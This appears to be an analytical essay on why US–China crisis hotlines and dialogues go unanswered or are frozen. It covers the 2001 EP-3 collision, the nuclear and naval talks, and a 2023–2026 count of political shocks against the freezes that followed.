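American calls had also gone unanswered in an earlier crisis, before the defence link existed. On Sunday 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with one of two Chinese fighters that were shadowing it. Admiral Dennis Blair, the American commander in the Pacific, said in a briefing that the EP-3 was about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan (Scoop, *US Navy Admiral Describes Aircraft Incident*, 2001). The fighter's pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a base on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for ten days.

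Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, needed almost half a day to find someone at the foreign ministry to talk to, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). American officials told the newspaper that Chinese government offices essentially closed on Sundays. The ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats, also says nobody was at the ministry. But Prueher says in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* that ministry officials "weren't accepting any phone calls from us". The embassy would have had difficulty telling whether the office was empty or officials were deliberately refusing to answer.

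Even an official who answered might have known little. According to Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, most analysts at the time believed that the Chinese military controlled what the leadership heard about the cause of the collision, which would have constrained the foreign ministry's negotiators. Officials on a crisis line can pass on only what their own forces have told them, and here the forces that had the facts also had a reason to slant them.

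George W. Bush had been president for ten weeks, and his staff urgently wanted to know whether Beijing was testing him. A participant recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part II* that American analysts blamed the individual pilot and concluded that Beijing had not planned the collision. They did not need an assurance from Beijing to reach this view, and one might not have persuaded them anyway.

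Contact resumed quickly in 2001. On 2 April, Bush said publicly that his government had been in contact with China (Bush, 2001, *Remarks on the United States Navy Surveillance Aircraft Incident*). The rest of the crisis concerned the crew and what Washington would say about the pilot's death. A faster telephone connection might have spared Prueher a day of worry, but it would not have settled who was to blame.

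### Why nobody picks up

The defence link agreed in 2008 gave Beijing another way to receive urgent calls, but it works more like an appointment system than a direct line. One capital asks the other for an encrypted call or video conference between senior officials. The other has 48 hours or more to reply, though nothing in the agreement stops the officials from talking immediately (Associated Press, 2023).

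The link's early record was poor. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, remembers the telephone "just rang". American and Chinese officers spoke about 24 hours later. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, says Chinese staff answered test calls, but if an American raised something sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened.

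#### Protest

In 2023 Beijing described its refusal as a protest. Tan tied it to the shootdown, and Chinese diplomats were complaining through other channels at the time. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that China opens and closes channels to show its pleasure or displeasure. If he is right, Beijing refuses to talk in order to send a message, and it has no reason to resume quickly.

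However, Beijing had also rebuffed Austin after an incident in which the United States had not fired. Weeks earlier, a Chinese fighter had flown within 20 feet of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. Austin tried and failed to speak to his counterpart about it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Beijing may have regarded the reconnaissance flight as the offence, as it usually does. But if every such flight justifies refusing a call, the line will be closed during most of the incidents for which Washington wants it.

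#### Waiting for the leadership

The delays of 2001 and 2009 and Sedney's account of the staff who answered the telephone all fit the explanation that nobody may speak before the Party leadership has decided. These staff might want to help, but they could lose their careers for saying something unauthorised to an American.

This explanation fits February 2023 less well. By the day after the shootdown, Beijing had a firm enough position for Xie to deliver a formal complaint. Four days later, the defence ministry defended its refusal without suggesting that Wei had needed more time. Chinese leaders could have let Wei call Austin and simply repeat the protest, although a live conversation is harder to approve than a written protest because a minister might have to answer an unexpected question.

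The limits on Chinese officers are also looser than they look. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the American government was stable and would not attack China. They talked for more than an hour. Chen attributes Li's willingness to talk mainly to Beijing's uncertainty about American politics. The leadership may well have authorised the call first, but a Chinese general could evidently talk at length with his American counterpart when Beijing wanted information.

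#### Distrust of the line

That call fits the view of Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, who told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Chinese answer "when they think it would be helpful to them". Leaders who already see hotlines as a safety net for Americans have further reasons to refuse. Chen writes that taking a call can look like accepting American operations near China. He also cites a 2020 PLA text on strategy, which suggests that China should use unavoidable crises for political ends. Talking early might give away that advantage.

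Distrust explains why Chinese staff would accept holiday greetings and test calls on a line they would not use for anything important. Unlike protest, it also explains why Beijing was reluctant to use these lines in a crisis even when relations were warmer, as Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, observed. But distrust alone would not explain why Tan gave such a specific reason in 2023, unless the reason was mostly for show.

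The explanations can also apply at different moments in the same crisis. In the first hours, nobody in Beijing may have permission to speak. Once the leaders meet, they may decide to stay silent, either as a protest or because they expect nothing good from the call. If so, the half-day delay of 2001 is weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, while a refusal that lasts for days, as in 2023, reflects a choice. This seems the most plausible account, though the record covers only a handful of incidents and comes largely from American witnesses.

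### How to tell the explanations apart

A Chinese log of when each request arrived and when a senior leader saw it would be better evidence. Historians could use it to separate the hours lost to procedure from the hours in which leaders had decided not to answer. Neither government is likely to publish such a log soon, so outsiders have to compare incidents instead.

The most useful incident for learning why China leaves calls unanswered would be one that Beijing did not blame on the United States, such as a near miss between two satellites, which the 2015 space line was set up to handle. If China refuses calls as a protest, it should answer this one normally, because it would have nothing to protest. If officials are waiting for permission to answer, replies through the embassy and the foreign ministry should be late too. If Chinese officials replied promptly by some other route but did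 not answer the line, that would indicate that they distrust it.

It would also help to know how often Beijing places urgent calls itself. The accounts of 2001, 2009 and 2023 all describe Americans trying to reach Chinese officials. China using a line for its own warnings would be good evidence that it no longer saw the line as an American device. One answered call from Washington would be weaker evidence, because Milley's call was answered and Wei still did not pick up two years later.

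Why a call goes unanswered matters a great deal for any line meant for the first hours of an incident, including the AI incident channel agreed in 2026. If officials are waiting for permission, the two governments could agree in advance to use the simple acknowledgements that Ruhl proposes, let a duty officer confirm basic facts without approval from above, and set a deadline much shorter than 48 hours. These measures wouldn't stop leaders who want to protest from ordering the duty officer not to answer. A line that closes in protest would also tend to fail in the most serious incidents, because that is when governments are most likely to blame each other.

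When one side refuses calls in protest, a second route is more useful than a better telephone. In 2023 Chinese diplomats carried messages while their defence minister refused to speak, and Sherman said that the Chinese embassy relayed American messages to Beijing faithfully. A simple warning could be sent that way, but a question is harder because someone who knows the facts has to answer it. In 2001 the White House wanted to know whether the collision was deliberate, and the people best placed to say were Chinese officers on Hainan whom no American in Washington or Beijing could call.

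## Can talks on shared dangers be kept apart from politics?

China stopped nuclear talks with the United States in 1999 and again in 2024, although nuclear weapons should be the easiest case for keeping talks on shared dangers apart from politics. People who favor this separation argue that a few regular talks can continue when relations are bad, even if Beijing does not answer every call, because both countries would suffer from the same disaster.

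### The embassy bombing of 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists and wounded 21 embassy staff, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. Bill Clinton called it a tragic mistake. On 10 May the ministry announced that China would suspend senior military exchanges and the human rights dialogue, and postpone consultations on non-proliferation, arms control and international security. A second ministry account describes the military exchanges as postponed too, so officials may have chosen between "suspend" and "postpone" less carefully than they did in 2022.

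Washington also limited contact, postponing all official visits to China after violent demonstrations against Americans in Chinese cities, RFE/RL (1999) reported. Clinton apologised to Jiang Zemin by telephone on 14 May. In June an American envoy took the results of an investigation to Beijing, but the Chinese government rejected them as unconvincing.

Almost any government would have stopped some talks after such an attack, so the freeze alone is weak evidence that talks on shared dangers can't be kept apart from politics. The order in which the talks resumed is better evidence. In November, Defense Secretary William Cohen said that China had signalled a willingness to reopen military contacts (Diamond, 1999, *CHINA HINTS AT POSSIBLE TALKS WITH U.S. MILITARY*). Formal military talks followed in January 2000. By then Washington had agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and wounded and $28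 million for the damaged embassy, so this episode fits better than most with Beijing's claim that contact resumes after the other side makes amends.

Arms control talks took longer to recover than port calls and officer exchanges. If a shared danger protected a channel, they should have recovered first. In February 2000 China received Norman Wulf, the State Department official directly responsible for non-proliferation, but they discussed a coming UN conference rather than either country's conduct. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Quietly Rekindle Key Discussions* reported that China would discuss only multilateral questions, and only when it saw a benefit for itself.

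### Who ended the laboratory exchange

A smaller nuclear channel closed the same year. It had begun in the 1990s, when American weapons laboratories started working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear warheads. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory until 1997 and helped start the exchange, recounts its history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He is not a neutral source, but he knew most of the people involved.

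The State Department approved the exchange in July 1994. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material. Theft of this material was a clear shared danger, since it might end up anywhere. Officials from six American agencies supervised the work and confined it to safeguards and non-proliferation, although the Chinese scientists had also wanted to collaborate on basic research and the safety of nuclear weapons.

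Then a committee of the US House of Representatives under Christopher Cox investigated Chinese spying at the laboratories. It concluded, in a classified report completed in January 1999, that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but thought it had probably used them to inform its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also warned against simply abandoning scientific contacts.

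The Cox Report also implicated the exchange, suggesting that weapons scientists from the two countries had been meeting without control, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999). The laboratory replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the beginning.

Hecker writes that the Chinese government ended the contacts because of the report. American agencies and Congress were strongly discouraging them at the same time, so the exchange would have struggled even if Beijing had wanted to continue. The conditions that China later set for resuming the work all concerned the accusations of spying, which suggests that the embassy bombing that spring was not the reason.

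Those conditions came from General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to him proposing to resume cooperation. Qian wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and he eventually said the Chinese would have to get over it.

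Hu Side, a former head of the CAEP, told Hecker why Qian would not give way. Many people in China, including relatives and friends of the scientists who had built the country's weapons, had believed the Cox Report and come to see those scientists as thieves. Hu himself wanted the cooperation to resume. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter.

As with the hacking indictment of 2014, an American accusation concerned the subject of the talks, Beijing set a condition that Washington never met, and some of the work resumed under another arrangement. From 2005 the American laboratories cooperated mainly with a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing, and Chinese officials told their staff not to use the term "lab-to-lab". Before the 2008 Olympics, the two sides improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. But the weapons scientists mostly stayed away,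 and Hecker does not know how much of the improved practice reached their sites.

China could wait partly because it had another partner. The CAEP had been working with Russian weapons institutes since the early 1990s, and in 2020 its president was writing to them about their continuing cooperation. The United States had no other comparable source of insight into China's weapons complex.

One official nuclear channel did survive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, kept working with its Chinese counterparts after 1999. One of its commissioners visited China in the spring of 2001, the same season as the EP-3 collision. China was building reactors and wanted to regulate them well, and nobody had accused the regulators of helping spies.

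### A single round of nuclear consultations

The Biden administration tried to open a more ambitious channel. On 6 November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first formal arms-control talks in almost five years, but no second round followed. The following January a White House official publicly urged Beijing to respond to "some of our more substantive ideas on risk reduction", according to VOA News' *China says nuclear arms talks with US halted over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

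In July 2024 American officials told reporters that China had declined another meeting. On 17 July Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that China would "hold off" a new round (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024) presents the announcement as a response to the reports from American officials. Lin said repeated arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations, and he held Washington entirely responsible (DW, 2024, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*). Matthew Miller, the State Department's spokesman, called the decision "unfortunate" (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*).

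The arms sales are probably not the whole explanation. Beijing had left American proposals unanswered for months, and it gave a public reason only after Washington had revealed the refusal. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that Lin's full statement and disappointing talks among officials and among outside experts point to other motives (Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*). Beijing also did not apply the argument about atmosphere to all contacts, since the DPCT met and the theatre commanders spoke two months after the halt.

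One of those motives may come from the difference in size between the two arsenals. Hecker estimates that China has perhaps 600 weapons and the United States roughly 5,200. China says nobody should "ask the restrained to do more". A nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, but talks about preventing one are not equally useful to both. Washington wants to know what China is building and how large its arsenal will become. Beijing would give up some of the secrecy that protects its smaller force, in return for information about an American arsenal that is already better known.

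Two years later, the consultations had not resumed. At the end of July 2026, Hecker described military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent" and wrote that official relations had led to no dialogue on arms control or strategic stability.

Lin said, however, that China was still ready to communicate about international arms control on the basis of mutual respect, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). China had also treated multilateral issues separately from bilateral ones in 2000, when it would discuss a UN conference with Wulf but not bilateral complaints, and in 2022, when it stopped climate talks with Washington but stayed in the UN negotiations. Leaving a multilateral forum would offend many governments and make Beijing look isolated, while a bilateral meeting has no other members to object.

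### The navies that kept meeting

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union created the best-known channel to outlast political crises. In the 1960s, the two countries' ships and aircraft were following each other closely enough to collide. Washington proposed talks on safety at sea in April 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

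The agreement told captains to follow the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions, to use standard signals and to keep clear of carriers that were launching aircraft. It banned simulated attacks and shining searchlights onto the bridges of the other side's ships. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, but the Americans refused, and the two sides postponed the question. They had still not settled it 45 years later, according to Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, in an account for the U.S. Naval Institute. The two countries signed the agreement at the same summit as the first treaties limiting nuclear weapons, which got most of the attention.

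Officers from the two navies then met every year to review the incidents. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to these meetings, because the officers who attended were enforcing the rules at sea or might later do so. They could discuss a particular captain's conduct without first settling whose foreign policy was to blame.

David Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, when the US and Soviet fleets faced each other in the Mediterranean, as the first major test of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Relations worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and the shooting down of a Korean airliner, KAL 007, in 1983. The naval reviews became the only direct contact left between the two militaries, and officers also used them to raise other matters. Winkler concludes that the navy channel changed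 behaviour at sea more than ordinary diplomacy had.

Politicians never left the US–Soviet naval talks entirely alone. Reagan Library's *Navy*, a folder of White House papers, lists memos about the talks that the State Department and the national security adviser exchanged in April 1981, three months into Ronald Reagan's presidency. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, protested by removing the social events from that year's naval review in Washington, and the Soviets withdrew. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Weinberger Scuttles Sense* complained that he had acted over the Navy's objections and without asking the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

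Weinberger did not cancel the meeting, and he may not have expected to lose it. But a dispute over a soldier's death in Germany prevented that year's review, even though the admirals wanted to meet and the subject was safety. This suggests that putting professionals in charge is not enough to keep such talks apart from politics.

Moss mentions other breaks of several years. After Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014, Congress restricted military cooperation with Russia. The US and Russian navies still met in Rhode Island in July 2017 for what EU Reporter's *#INCSEA* (2017) called "a professional discussion" of encounters between their ships and aircraft. A channel can therefore miss some years and still last for decades, which is a more realistic standard than never missing a meeting.

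### A copy that did not last as well

The MMCA is an unusually good comparison because its drafters copied much of the 1972 agreement. According to a 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, American negotiators kept many of the provisions but avoided the phrase "incidents at sea", which sounded too much like the Cold War. Both agreements provide for yearly consultations, in which officers do much of the talking, and both leave the details of the meetings between the parties. Beijing has nevertheless cancelled MMCA meetings several times.

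Something other than the written design must therefore explain the different results. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which argues against giving China its own version of the Soviet agreement, offers two likely causes. One is that the ships harassing American vessels are often Chinese law-enforcement ships, fishing boats or small freighters, which a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover. This problem looks fixable, since Washington and Moscow extended their own agreement to non-military ships in 1973.

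The disagreement about the law of the sea is more serious. The Soviet Union had a global navy and wanted to sail freely, as the United States did. China objects to much of what American ships and aircraft do near its coast, some of it in waters China claims. Soviet officers could agree to safer encounters without conceding anything, but a Chinese officer who discusses how to intercept a reconnaissance plane safely may seem to accept that the flights will continue.

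Moscow had disputes of this kind too, but kept them out of the naval reviews. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that were testing Soviet territorial claims in the Black Sea. The governments then negotiated a separate understanding on the right of warships to pass through territorial waters. They could handle the issue separately because it concerned a small part of the sea. The disputed areas off China, however, are where the US and Chinese militaries most often meet.

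### Experts in place of officials

When Beijing cut off the American laboratories in 1999, it still let its weapons scientists meet other Americans. The CAEP kept holding Track 1.5 meetings with academics such as John Lewis of Stanford University, and it stayed in touch with a committee of the US National Academies through a group of Chinese arms control scientists. Hecker could not revive the old exchange while he worked at Los Alamos, but after he moved to Stanford in 2005 he could organise workshops with many of the same Chinese colleagues, because his new employer was not part of the US government.

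The workshops replaced a fair amount of what the laboratories had lost. Between 2014 and 2022 they covered the security of nuclear material, ways to trace it after a theft and the analysis of terrorist threats. Hecker also visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010, passing through Beijing each time, and afterwards exchanged information with Hu about the country's nuclear programme. The Chinese had a good reason to see him, because they had almost no access to the North Korean sites.

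The experts could not inspect a weapons facility or install equipment in one, and they could not make promises on their governments' behalf. Hecker briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Biden's on North Korea but thinks he had little effect on policy. In a 2020 review that Hecker summarises, Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory found that the nuclear dialogues had helped each side understand the other's doctrine and vocabulary, but had not produced lasting changes in policy or much reduced the mistrust. Roberts wanted clearer support from officials, which a freeze removes.

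Experts can sometimes explain what officials have failed to convey, as the Americans at the 2022 Track II meeting did with the postponed missile test. This helps only modestly, and Beijing had probably made its main decisions by the time the explanation reached the right people.

Quiet cyber contacts had similar limits after the 2014 indictment, when it took a presidential visit to produce commitments. The comparison is harder to make for AI because neither government has announced a freeze of official AI talks that would require outside experts to fill in. These experts might have more to offer on AI than on nuclear matters, because companies rather than state laboratories hold much of the knowledge about AI systems.

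Expert meetings can also weaken even if no one ends them. China severely restricted foreign travel by Hecker's colleagues after 2013, so most of the meetings had to take place in China, and the pandemic then interrupted them. By July 2026 he considered Track II dialogue on nuclear matters limited. A government that relies on experts as a backup channel may find, when it needs them, that they have hardly met for years.

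### Five features compared

Five features might explain which of these channels lasted: equal value to both sides, low publicity, professional leadership, a written duty to meet, and distance from any dispute over sovereignty. The entries below are judgements, some of them debatable.

| Channel | Equal value? | Low publicity? | Led by professionals? | Written duty to meet? | Tied to a sovereignty dispute? | Outcome |
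|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms-control consultations, 1999 | Unclear | No | No | None known | Yes, through the embassy bombing | Postponed, with a partial return in 2000 |
| Laboratory exchange | Partly | Until 1999 | Yes, under political supervision | None known | No | Ended in 1999 |
| Nuclear consultations, 2023 | No | No | No | None known | Yes, through Taiwan | Halted after one round |
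| MMCA | Less to Beijing | Mostly | Largely | Yes | Yes | Cancelled repeatedly, later resumed |
| US–Soviet naval reviews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Mostly continued |
| Civilian nuclear regulators | Probably | Yes | Yes | None known | No | Continued |
| Expert nuclear meetings | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Continued, later shrank |

A written duty to meet seems to matter least. Beijing skipped the meetings that the MMCA required, while the expert meetings went on for years without any such requirement. A written duty may still help a channel recover, because officials can resume an existing series of meetings instead of negotiating a new one.

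Many of the channels that survived were led by professionals and got little publicity. The laboratory exchange did not survive, even though scientists ran its daily work and few people had heard of it. Once newspapers were reporting on Chinese spies at Los Alamos, the exchange had no public reputation to protect it and few politicians who would defend it. Low publicity helps keep a channel out of unrelated disputes, but it helps much less when the accusation is about the channel itself.

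Two factors fit the outcomes best: how equally the two sides valued a channel, and how far it was from sovereignty disputes. These are hard to separate, because the two channels that Beijing stopped over Taiwan, the nuclear consultations and the MMCA, were also ones that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. None of the seven channels was both clearly valuable to Beijing and closely tied to Taiwan, so they cannot show whether Beijing's need for a channel can outweigh its concern over sovereignty. The laboratory exchange failed without any sovereignty dispute, and the Chinese participants who valued it could not overcome the opposition of a general who felt personally insulted.

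Seven channels are far too few to test five features, and they are not a random sample. Historians remember the naval agreement because it succeeded, while small exchanges that ended quietly leave few records. A channel's survival can also bias judgments of how valuable it was to both sides. The comparison between the MMCA and its Soviet model is the strongest evidence here because the two texts are so alike. It supports the fairly narrow claim that good design cannot make up for a lack of common interest, but it does not show that common interest would be enough.

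### Did both sides fear the same accident?

The usual objection to the Soviet example is that the channel survived mainly because both governments feared a collision, and that insulation from politics had little to do with it. The US Naval History and Heritage Command writes that both sides knew an accident between heavily armed warships could lead to a global war. A review for Air University of Winkler's later book concludes that the navies cooperated "not just despite broader political tensions but also because of them". On this account, the channel survived the bad years because both governments were most afraid of a collision then.

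If Beijing thinks the same fear affects mainly Washington, the Soviet example is a poor guide. Rising tension would then make Chinese leaders less willing to meet, because American anxiety would give them more leverage. The freeze of 2022 and 2023 seems to fit this pattern.

The objection seems right about the cause, but fear was less fixed than it implies. Moscow took more than two and a half years to accept the American proposal of 1968, in a decade when its navy was growing into a major force with far more ships to lose. The argument against a Chinese version of the agreement rested partly on the claim that China lacked a navy with global reach, which is less accurate every year. Fear also did not prevent accidents, which were part of the reason the two sides kept meeting. The Naval Historical Foundation (2018) reports that Winkler lists more than 300 reportable incidents between American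 ships and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972.

Talks can also help create the fear they depend on. When Hecker first raised nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. It took several visits, and accounts of the 11 September 2001 attacks and of the material left at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, to persuade them that it was. The Chinese government then worked closely with American agencies to secure nuclear sites before the Olympics, even though Washington still had not met Qian's conditions.

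## Shocks after which the talks went on

US–China talks usually make the news when one side halts them, so a history based on news coverage leaves out the arms sales, indictments and other provocations after which the talks continued.

On 23 and 24 November 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing, a week after Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips. More American tariffs were already expected, and Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called that week for consultations "based on equality", according to UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*. Any estimate of how likely a shock is to stop talks has to count meetings like this one.

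### Disputes from 2023 to 2025

Some shocks led to no new suspensions because few talks were left to suspend. Beijing had already cancelled the main military talks when Taiwan's President Tsai met US House Speaker Kevin McCarthy in April 2023, and it responded with military exercises.

In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged seven Chinese nationals over years of hacking by a group that security researchers call APT31. The charges resembled those of 2014, and Beijing again rejected them, but this time it had no cyber dialogue left to suspend. Austin and Dong still held their first video call three weeks later, and the MMCA working group met the same month as the call.

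In December 2024, Beijing responded to the next large dispute by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used to make semiconductors. Mail.ru's *Китай отменил запрет на экспорт в США металлов для полупроводников* describes the ban as a response to new American limits on chip exports.

In 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent and restricted more exports, but they kept negotiating, meeting in Geneva, London and Stockholm. Around the London talks, Washington lifted controls on chip-design software in return for more Chinese sales of rare earths, metals required for many high-tech products, according to Business Standard's *China summons Nvidia over H20 chip security after US trade deal talks*. Beijing added rare-earth restrictions in October, then agreed to pause them after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30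 October.

Military contact also continued. The MMCA working group met in April and November, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. Hegseth met Dong in Kuala Lumpur the day after the Busan summit. TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness to respond* reports that they had held a call in September, before the October restrictions.

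It makes sense that a trade dispute would not stop trade talks, because each side needs the talks to turn its pressure into concessions. It is less obvious why the military talks continued, given how readily Beijing had frozen unrelated talks in 2022.

### The arms package of December 2025

That month Washington approved arms sales to Taiwan worth $11.1 billion, the largest package so far. China's foreign ministry promised "resolute and forceful measures" (Wang Panpan, 2026, *美媒：美国防部副部长“执着于访华”，都尚未成功*). Beijing did not announce a halt to any standing channel. The DPCT met in Washington the same month, but it is unclear whether the meeting came before or after the approval.

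Beijing retaliated by cancelling a round of negotiations with Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, about a trip he wanted to make to China. Mint's *China blocks Pentagon official's Beijing visit over $14 billion US arms package*, which relies on the Financial Times, adds that in May 2026 Beijing was withholding approval again, this time until Trump decided on a second arms package for Taiwan. The MMCA working group still met in Hawaii at the end of that month.

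There are conflicting accounts of the Colby affair. On the day of the Financial Times report, the South China Morning Post said Colby was expected to lead a delegation to China within weeks (Gokce (2026), in *US plans to send high-level security delegation to China*). Asked about the visit, Guo said only that China's opposition to the arms sales was consistent. In August Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, said Chinese officials had told him that an earlier decision on arms sales had delayed the visit, but that they were still trying to arrange it (Gökmen (2026), in *China yet to invite Pentagon policy chief to Beijing*).

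Protocol may also have been an obstacle to Colby's visit. In *中国拒绝美鹰派副防长访华？*, the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026) doubted that Beijing had refused Colby at all, and relayed Politico's point that no recent Pentagon policy chief had visited Beijing alone and that the Chinese military has no post equivalent to Colby's. But Schriver's account comes from Chinese officials and cites the arms sales, so protocol was probably not the only obstacle.

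### November 2026

There were several provocations within three weeks the following November. The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed a Chinese businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was working for China's Ministry of State Security. On 9 November Guo called the reports "groundless speculation, and a smear against China", according to The Tribune's *Smear campaign against China* (2026). Three days later his colleague Mao Ning accused Washington of inventing spy stories to justify a technological blockade.

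On the day Mao spoke, a senior Communist Party official hosted American political and business figures in Beijing for a dialogue that News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) calls "in-depth". The Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November. State media suggested that someone was trying to spoil an improving relationship. Financial Express' *Beijing rejects Chinese spy allegations involving Nvidia CEO* quotes Global Times on people "firing shots from the shadows" whenever relations improve. If so, breaking off talks would have given these people what they wanted.

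On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting computing power they could not buy. Global Times reported that Guo called this "economic coercion" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had not discussed the spying allegations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

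The two militaries held their MMCA talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The farm talks followed the next week. Washington then announced 20 percent tariffs on Chinese goods. Martin notes in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains* that this rate was in line with an earlier US–China agreement, but could double if trade talks collapsed.

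On 30 November three American departments and agencies warned companies that China had become a riskier place to do business. China's commerce ministry accused them of smearing the country and urged Washington to work towards a stable relationship (The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*). By early December neither government had announced that it was halting any talks because of these disputes, and Trump still expected to host Xi at a summit in Miami that month.

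### A rule and a count

In this section, a shock is a specific public act by one government, or by one of its leading politicians, that the other government condemned. It must concern Taiwan, airspace, alleged spying or hacking, tariffs or strategic technology. Acts that follow one another within about a month count as one shock, because outsiders could not tell which of them had prompted a freeze.

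Here, a freeze means that within three months of a shock, either government halted a standing channel or refused a particular call or meeting, and officials linked the halt or refusal to the shock. By this definition, ten prominent shocks from 2023 to early December 2026 produced three freezes.

| Date | Shock | Subject | New freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Chinese balloon and its shootdown | Airspace | Yes, by both governments |
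| April 2023 | Tsai's meeting with McCarthy | Taiwan | No, but military talks were already frozen |
| March 2024 | APT31 indictment | Hacking | No, but some military talks were still frozen |
| Mid-2024 | US arms sales | Taiwan | Yes, the nuclear consultations |
| Autumn 2024 | US arms sales | Taiwan | Yes, the ministers' meeting in Laos |
| December 2024 | US chip controls | Technology | No |
| Spring 2025 | Tariffs and export controls | Trade and technology | No |
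| October 2025 | Chinese limits on rare earths | Trade and technology | No |
| December 2025 | Record US arms package | Taiwan | No, but Beijing cancelled talks about Colby's visit |
| November 2026 | US chip limits, tariffs and business advisory | Trade and technology | None by early December |

The table omits the Nvidia affair because it began with a newspaper report, and Washington had not charged anyone or made a formal public accusation. It also omits the second arms package because Trump had not approved it. In March 2026 the United States postponed Trump's trip to Beijing and stopped preparing for it, but because of its war with Iran rather than anything China had done (Lenta.ru's *США отложили саммит с Китаем на неопределенный срок из-за Ирана* (2026)).

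The percentage moves a long way when doubtful cases change places.

| Change to the count | Freezes | Shocks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| The cancelled talks with Colby count as a freeze | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| The pending arms package also counts, as a shock with a freeze | 5 | 11 | 45% |
| The two refusals of 2024 do not count, because the arms sales were a pretext | 1 | 10 | 10% |
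| The two shocks that came when military talks were already frozen are left out | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| The Nvidia affair counts as a shock without a freeze | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| The six freezes from 1999 to 2022 are added | 9 | 16 | 56% |

The last row overstates the share of shocks that led to a freeze, because it adds old freezes without adding the old provocations that led to none. It shows how a history made up mostly of freezes can make them look like the normal response. The choice of what to count can also make the share too low. China's commerce ministry complains that the US Federal Communications Commission alone has introduced more than 20 measures against China since the Busan summit. If 20 of these counted as separate shocks without a freeze, the share would fall to 3 of 30, or 10 percent.

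Some freezes may also be missing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that command-level talks resumed in September 2026 "after a two-year freeze", when Admiral Paparo met General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command in Canada. Neither government had announced one. If Beijing was quietly turning down calls during those two years, some entries marked "no" are wrong. The November 2026 entry is also provisional, because the three months allowed by the rule have barely begun.

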